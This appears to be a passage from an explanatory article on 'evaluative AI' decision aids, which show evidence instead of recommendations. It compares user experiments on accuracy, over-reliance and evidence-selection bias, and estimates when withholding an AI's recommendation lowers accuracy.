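The evaluative AI group, shown in the last row, had the worst average score, not much better than the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. However, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates. The group was also significantly slower than the people who got a recommendation or no help.

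Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 looked at both sides for every individual, usually opening one within seconds of the other. People with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when they described how they decided. Kornowicz suspects that they handed some of the thinking over to the program, a problem evaluative AI was supposed to prevent.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. Le's AI was wrong about half the houses, so any display that made people less likely to agree with it had a large advantage. Kornowicz's AI was wrong about a quarter of the individuals. His participants also had to ask for the evidence, whereas Le's display showed some of it from the start.

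In the word-puzzle experiment described earlier, Benk and Miller also tested a version that let people explore the evidence without receiving a recommendation. People using this version required about as much evidence to answer "yes" as those working without AI. Those who received a recommendation required less, even when they could also explore alternatives. But accuracy was similar in all groups, and people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. People without AI were already very reluctant to answer "yes", so requiring as much evidence as they did was not necessarily better.

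Miller co-wrote both of the papers with favourable findings, while Kornowicz worked independently. All three experiments used members of the public, although Miller intended evaluative AI mainly for people with relevant expertise making consequential decisions.

*Criticality* (Srinivasan, Palani and Chang, 2026), a newer system, applies similar ideas to decisions with no fixed list of answers. It uses a language model to separate a decision into its purpose, assumptions, perspectives and implications. For each claim, it retrieves evidence and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. Thirteen people used both Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro. With Criticality, they were better able to steer and correct the process, and they produced better rationales for their decisions. This result doesn't establish that the decisions themselves improved, because a well-argued decision can still be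 wrong.

### How evidence can steer a decision

A program that makes no recommendation still determines what evidence a person sees, in what order and in what colour. This can cause evidence-selection bias, in which the person reaches a conclusion because of how the program selected or presented the evidence.

In the Hamburg scenario, pilots with continuous hints saw slightly wet runways marked in red at several airports, including Berlin. Many found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe, and one said it had made him consider Hanover. Pilots who saw the same information without the colours barely mentioned it. During the medical emergency, most pilots with continuous hints considered only the first airport in the table. The program had sorted the airports by flight time, which was reasonable in that emergency but would have been misleading in others.

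Evidence can also amount to a recommendation. In Le's model, the program's prediction is the hypothesis with the highest total weight, if all hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. Anyone who adds up the weights can then recover the answer the program withheld. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. This example supports Lehner and colleagues' point that partial analyses are also fallible advice.

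Defenders of evaluative AI can reply that it gives the person more control. She can ask about a hypothesis the program considers unlikely, look at evidence on both sides and give less weight to a finding she thinks is irrelevant. She cannot do any of this with a single recommendation. Pilots in Zhang's experiment could also change the criteria behind the program's recommendations, and five said they valued this. But control helps only if the person suspects a problem, and the pilots who chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic had no reason to change anything.

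She also needs enough knowledge to judge the evidence. In another experiment, which Zhang summarises, 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with help from an AI. Explanations that highlighted influential words reduced over-reliance when the biography was easy. They helped less as the biographies got harder, and may have increased over-reliance for the hardest ones. Those explanations were similar to the evidence in Le's and Kornowicz's displays, so the same problem may arise there.

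Miller anticipated the objection that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He argued that people would have more reason to engage with a program that follows their own way of deciding and lets them choose what to examine. Kornowicz's participants opened the evidence, but apparently without much thought. Miller also conceded that evaluative AI was unlikely to reduce mental effort and that users might like it less.

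### When the machine is the better judge

Withholding a good recommendation has a cost. Le's figures allow a rough estimate of when that cost exceeds the benefit. People who saw evidence for all three prices rejected the AI's correct answers 6.6 percentage points more often than people who saw its prediction, but accepted its wrong answers 20.6 points less often. Assume that these rates stay the same for AIs of different accuracy, and that everyone who departs from a wrong answer finds the right one. If the AI is right with probability p, showing the evidence gives better results only when

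(1 − p) × 20.6 > p × 6.6

which means that p must be below about 76%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would be right in up to 77% of cases with its prediction and up to 73% with the evidence for all three prices. They would do better still to accept every prediction. The threshold is lower if some people who reject a wrong answer choose another wrong one. In practice, the rates would probably change with a more accurate AI, whose evidence would point to the right answer more often.

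Miller proposed evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepted that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. An insurer with thousands of routine claims has little reason to show its staff three hypotheses for each one. A dermatologist with an unusual lesion has more time and can examine the patient for signs that the program did not use. But high stakes do not make her more accurate than the program. If the program is usually right when their diagnoses differ, withholding its answer may mean that some patients are misdiagnosed.
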